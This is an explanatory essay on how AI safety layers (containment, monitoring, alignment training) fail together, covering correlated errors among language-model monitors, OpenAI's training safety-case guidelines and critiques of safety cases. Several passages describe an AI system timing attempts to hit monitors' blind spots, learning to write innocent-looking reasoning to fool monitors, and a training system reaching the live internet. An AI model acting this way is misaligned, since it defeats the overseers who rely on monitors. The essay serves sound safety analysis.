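Suppose each of two layers misses 1% of harmful attempts. If the failures are independent, the second layer also misses 1% of the attempts that get past the first, so 0.01% of all attempts get past both. If the layers fail on exactly the same attempts, 1% get past both and the second layer adds no protection.

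Most real cases probably lie in between, because some attempts are harder to recognise than others. Suppose one attempt in 100 is hard to recognise, and each layer misses half of the hard attempts and about 0.5% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 1% of all attempts, as before. The table shows how many attempts would get past every layer.

| Misses per million attempts | Independent layers | Some attempts hard for every layer | Layers that always fail together |
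|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two layers | 100 | About 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Three layers | 1 | About 1,250 | 10,000 |

In the middle column, the same attempts are hard for every layer to catch, even though the layers have no fault in common. As a result, two layers together miss 25 times as many attempts as they would if they were independent. Adding the third layer halves the number of misses, whereas it would cut them by a factor of 100 if the layers were independent.

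To support a joint miss rate of 0.01% by testing the layers together, the developer would need about 30,000 harmful attempts with no joint miss. It takes less testing to collect the attempts that the first layer missed and run the second layer on those. If the first layer misses 100 out of 10,000 attempts and the second catches 75 of them, the joint miss rate is about 0.25%. A developer who knows only that each layer catches 99% of attempts when tested separately can't justify a joint miss rate much below 1%.

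The arithmetic also assumes that attempts occur independently of the layers' weaknesses. This is reasonable for a broken valve but less so for an AI system that might act only when it expects to succeed, since its attempts would then cluster in the hard cases, where the layers are weakest.

Some layers work in series rather than in parallel. In OpenAI's monitoring, classifiers check the system's internal activity for suspicious patterns and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, Help Net Security reports. If the investigators receive only what the classifiers pass on, they can't recover anything the classifiers miss. If the first stage misses 1% of harmful actions and the second wrongly dismisses 1% of those it receives, the chain misses 1.99%. The second stage is still worth having because it filters out false alarms that would otherwise overwhelm the staff, but it doesn't make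 the monitor more sensitive.

Containment and monitoring are closer to parallel layers. In September 2026, a system in training reached the live internet through a faulty network setting. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The second layer worked on that occasion after the first had failed, but one success doesn't establish how often monitoring will catch a breach, and the monitor didn't prevent this one. Whether 18 minutes is fast enough depends on what the system can do in that time.

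### When AI systems make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one AI system to grade or monitor another, but the two may have the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 language models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and on a task screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

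Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between accurate models. The measure ignores questions that either model answered correctly, so high accuracy can't raise it automatically. Other measures gave similar results. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are nearly right and better models are more likely to choose them. That matters for explaining the result, but a second safeguard adds no protection in a case where both fail, whatever the reason.

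The 60% is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It cannot be used directly in the calculation for two layers, which requires the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. A monitor usually has only two answers, "harmful" and "harmless", so two monitors that both miss an attack always give the same wrong answer. Answering exam questions is also a different task from spotting dangerous behaviour. The study is a good reason not to assume independence, but the developer still has to measure how often the monitors miss the same attacks.

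The overlap can change which monitor is best. Suppose a system writes 1,000 pieces of faulty code. A monitor from the same developer misses only 5% of faults in a general test but 30% of this system's faults, because it tends to make the same mistakes. A monitor from another company misses 8% of both. The first does better on the general test but misses 300 of the system's faults, compared with 80 for the second. Using another company's monitor won't always help this much, because the study found that accurate models tend to make similar errors even when different companies build them.

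Safeguards of a different kind help more. For example, disconnecting a network from the internet can block a harmful action even if the intention behind it goes undetected. But OpenAI expects AI systems to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other AI systems. If one family of systems reviews the training data, helps to build the sandbox and monitors the result, a single blind spot could weaken all three safeguards.

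### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI published its first guidelines for combining these safeguards in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

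卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, staff and AI agents check the training data and fix any exercises in which the system could earn a high score by cheating. For containment, engineers secure the sandbox and the computers that host it. For monitoring, the developer sets a deadline for answering high-priority alerts, and the run pauses automatically if nobody answers in time.

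One recommendation, The Indian Express reports, is that the automated graders that reward the system should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If they did, the system could learn to write reasoning that looks innocent, and monitors that rely on that reasoning would miss more misbehavior. Alignment scores could then improve while monitoring became less effective, and a developer who examined the two safeguards separately would see only the improvement.

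The guidelines also include procedures for finding weak connections in the argument. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report, checking the argument for gaps and estimating the risk independently, and the training team must answer it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case, the developer must be ready to pause every run that relied on that case. This is stricter than the US rule for errors in loss-of-coolant models, which lets an owner keep operating on an estimate, though pausing a training run is easier than shutting down a power station.

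It remains unclear how to decide whether the three safeguards are enough together. thezvi's outline of the guidelines includes an item on whether the list of remaining risks is complete, but no rule for combining the results. He thinks fully implementing the guidelines would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists, and wants prevented attempts to count as incidents. Counting attempts would also help a developer estimate how often its layers fail together, which it cannot do without knowing how often the system tests them.

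The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished system. OpenAI's post of 18 November deals with the later stages. During training, the company relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain of the system's alignment. As the system gains wider access, the company has to rely more on alignment and other controls. At each stage OpenAI judges whether the "combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". That is the right question, but the wording sets no acceptance limit. Judging the protections in combination also means that a safety case for training doesn't carry over to release, because a monitor that was adequate behind a sandbox may be inadequate without one.

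### Putting a number on the whole case

In its 2024 sketches, Anthropic suggested that a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but doubted that anyone could mathematically prove a system's real-world safety. Such a bound would let reviewers compare cases and see how much a weak connection between lines of evidence matters.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to assess confidence in an inability argument about cyber misuse. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for defeaters, or reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. They found it hard to express confidence as a number.

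As a simplified example, suppose the main claim depends on four narrower claims, and reviewers are 99% confident in each. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 4%. One of the four is that the risk models cover every serious kind of attack. If a second group of reviewers is only 90% confident in this claim, the bound rises to 13%. No test can settle which group is right, so the final figure depends mainly on an opinion about what everyone may have overlooked.

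To make such opinions easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had AI systems carry out a Delphi exercise, in which a panel gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. Others can inspect the record and repeat the exercise. But AI systems make similar mistakes, so five systems that all estimate 95% may provide little more evidence than one. Repeating the exercise with the same systems would also reproduce their errors.

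Barrett and colleagues argue that producing the estimates can improve the safety case even if nobody trusts the final number. They also propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Clymer similarly expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. These are good reasons to use numbers inside a developer's team, where a low estimate shows people where to look, but they don't justify releasing a system because the final number is 96%.

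Researchers at the University of York start from the system's surroundings instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reconsiders the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Habli and other York researchers had earlier proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. A balanced case weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case brings the technical and social evidence together so that others can trace it. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context.

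This approach suits the problem of joins, since many of them lie outside the AI system. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists input filters, identity checks, monitoring and incident response among the processes around a system, and notes that analysts who study each process alone may miss some of the interactions between them. A wider case has more joins to check, and analysts must also decide where the system ends. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers who draw the boundary too narrowly miss risks they are responsible for, while drawing it too widely makes them answerable for things they can't control. He doubts that established safety methods can simply be applied to advanced AI, because doing so quickly raises unsolved scientific questions.

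Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further and opposes using safety cases to decide how fast AI development proceeds. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a system capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and companies could continue dangerously with the reviewers' approval. A case about releasing one system would also overlook other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research. He would rather restrict AI research directly for now, for example by barring developers from doing it with AI systems less than six months old, while people develop a science of risk assessment.

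Westover's objection is persuasive when the conclusion depends on multiplying small failure rates that nobody has measured together. It is weaker when a safety case is used to argue for stopping. If the dissenting report shows that a safeguard was tested only with an earlier system, or that two layers miss the same attacks, the developer has a reason to pause even if nobody can calculate the total risk.
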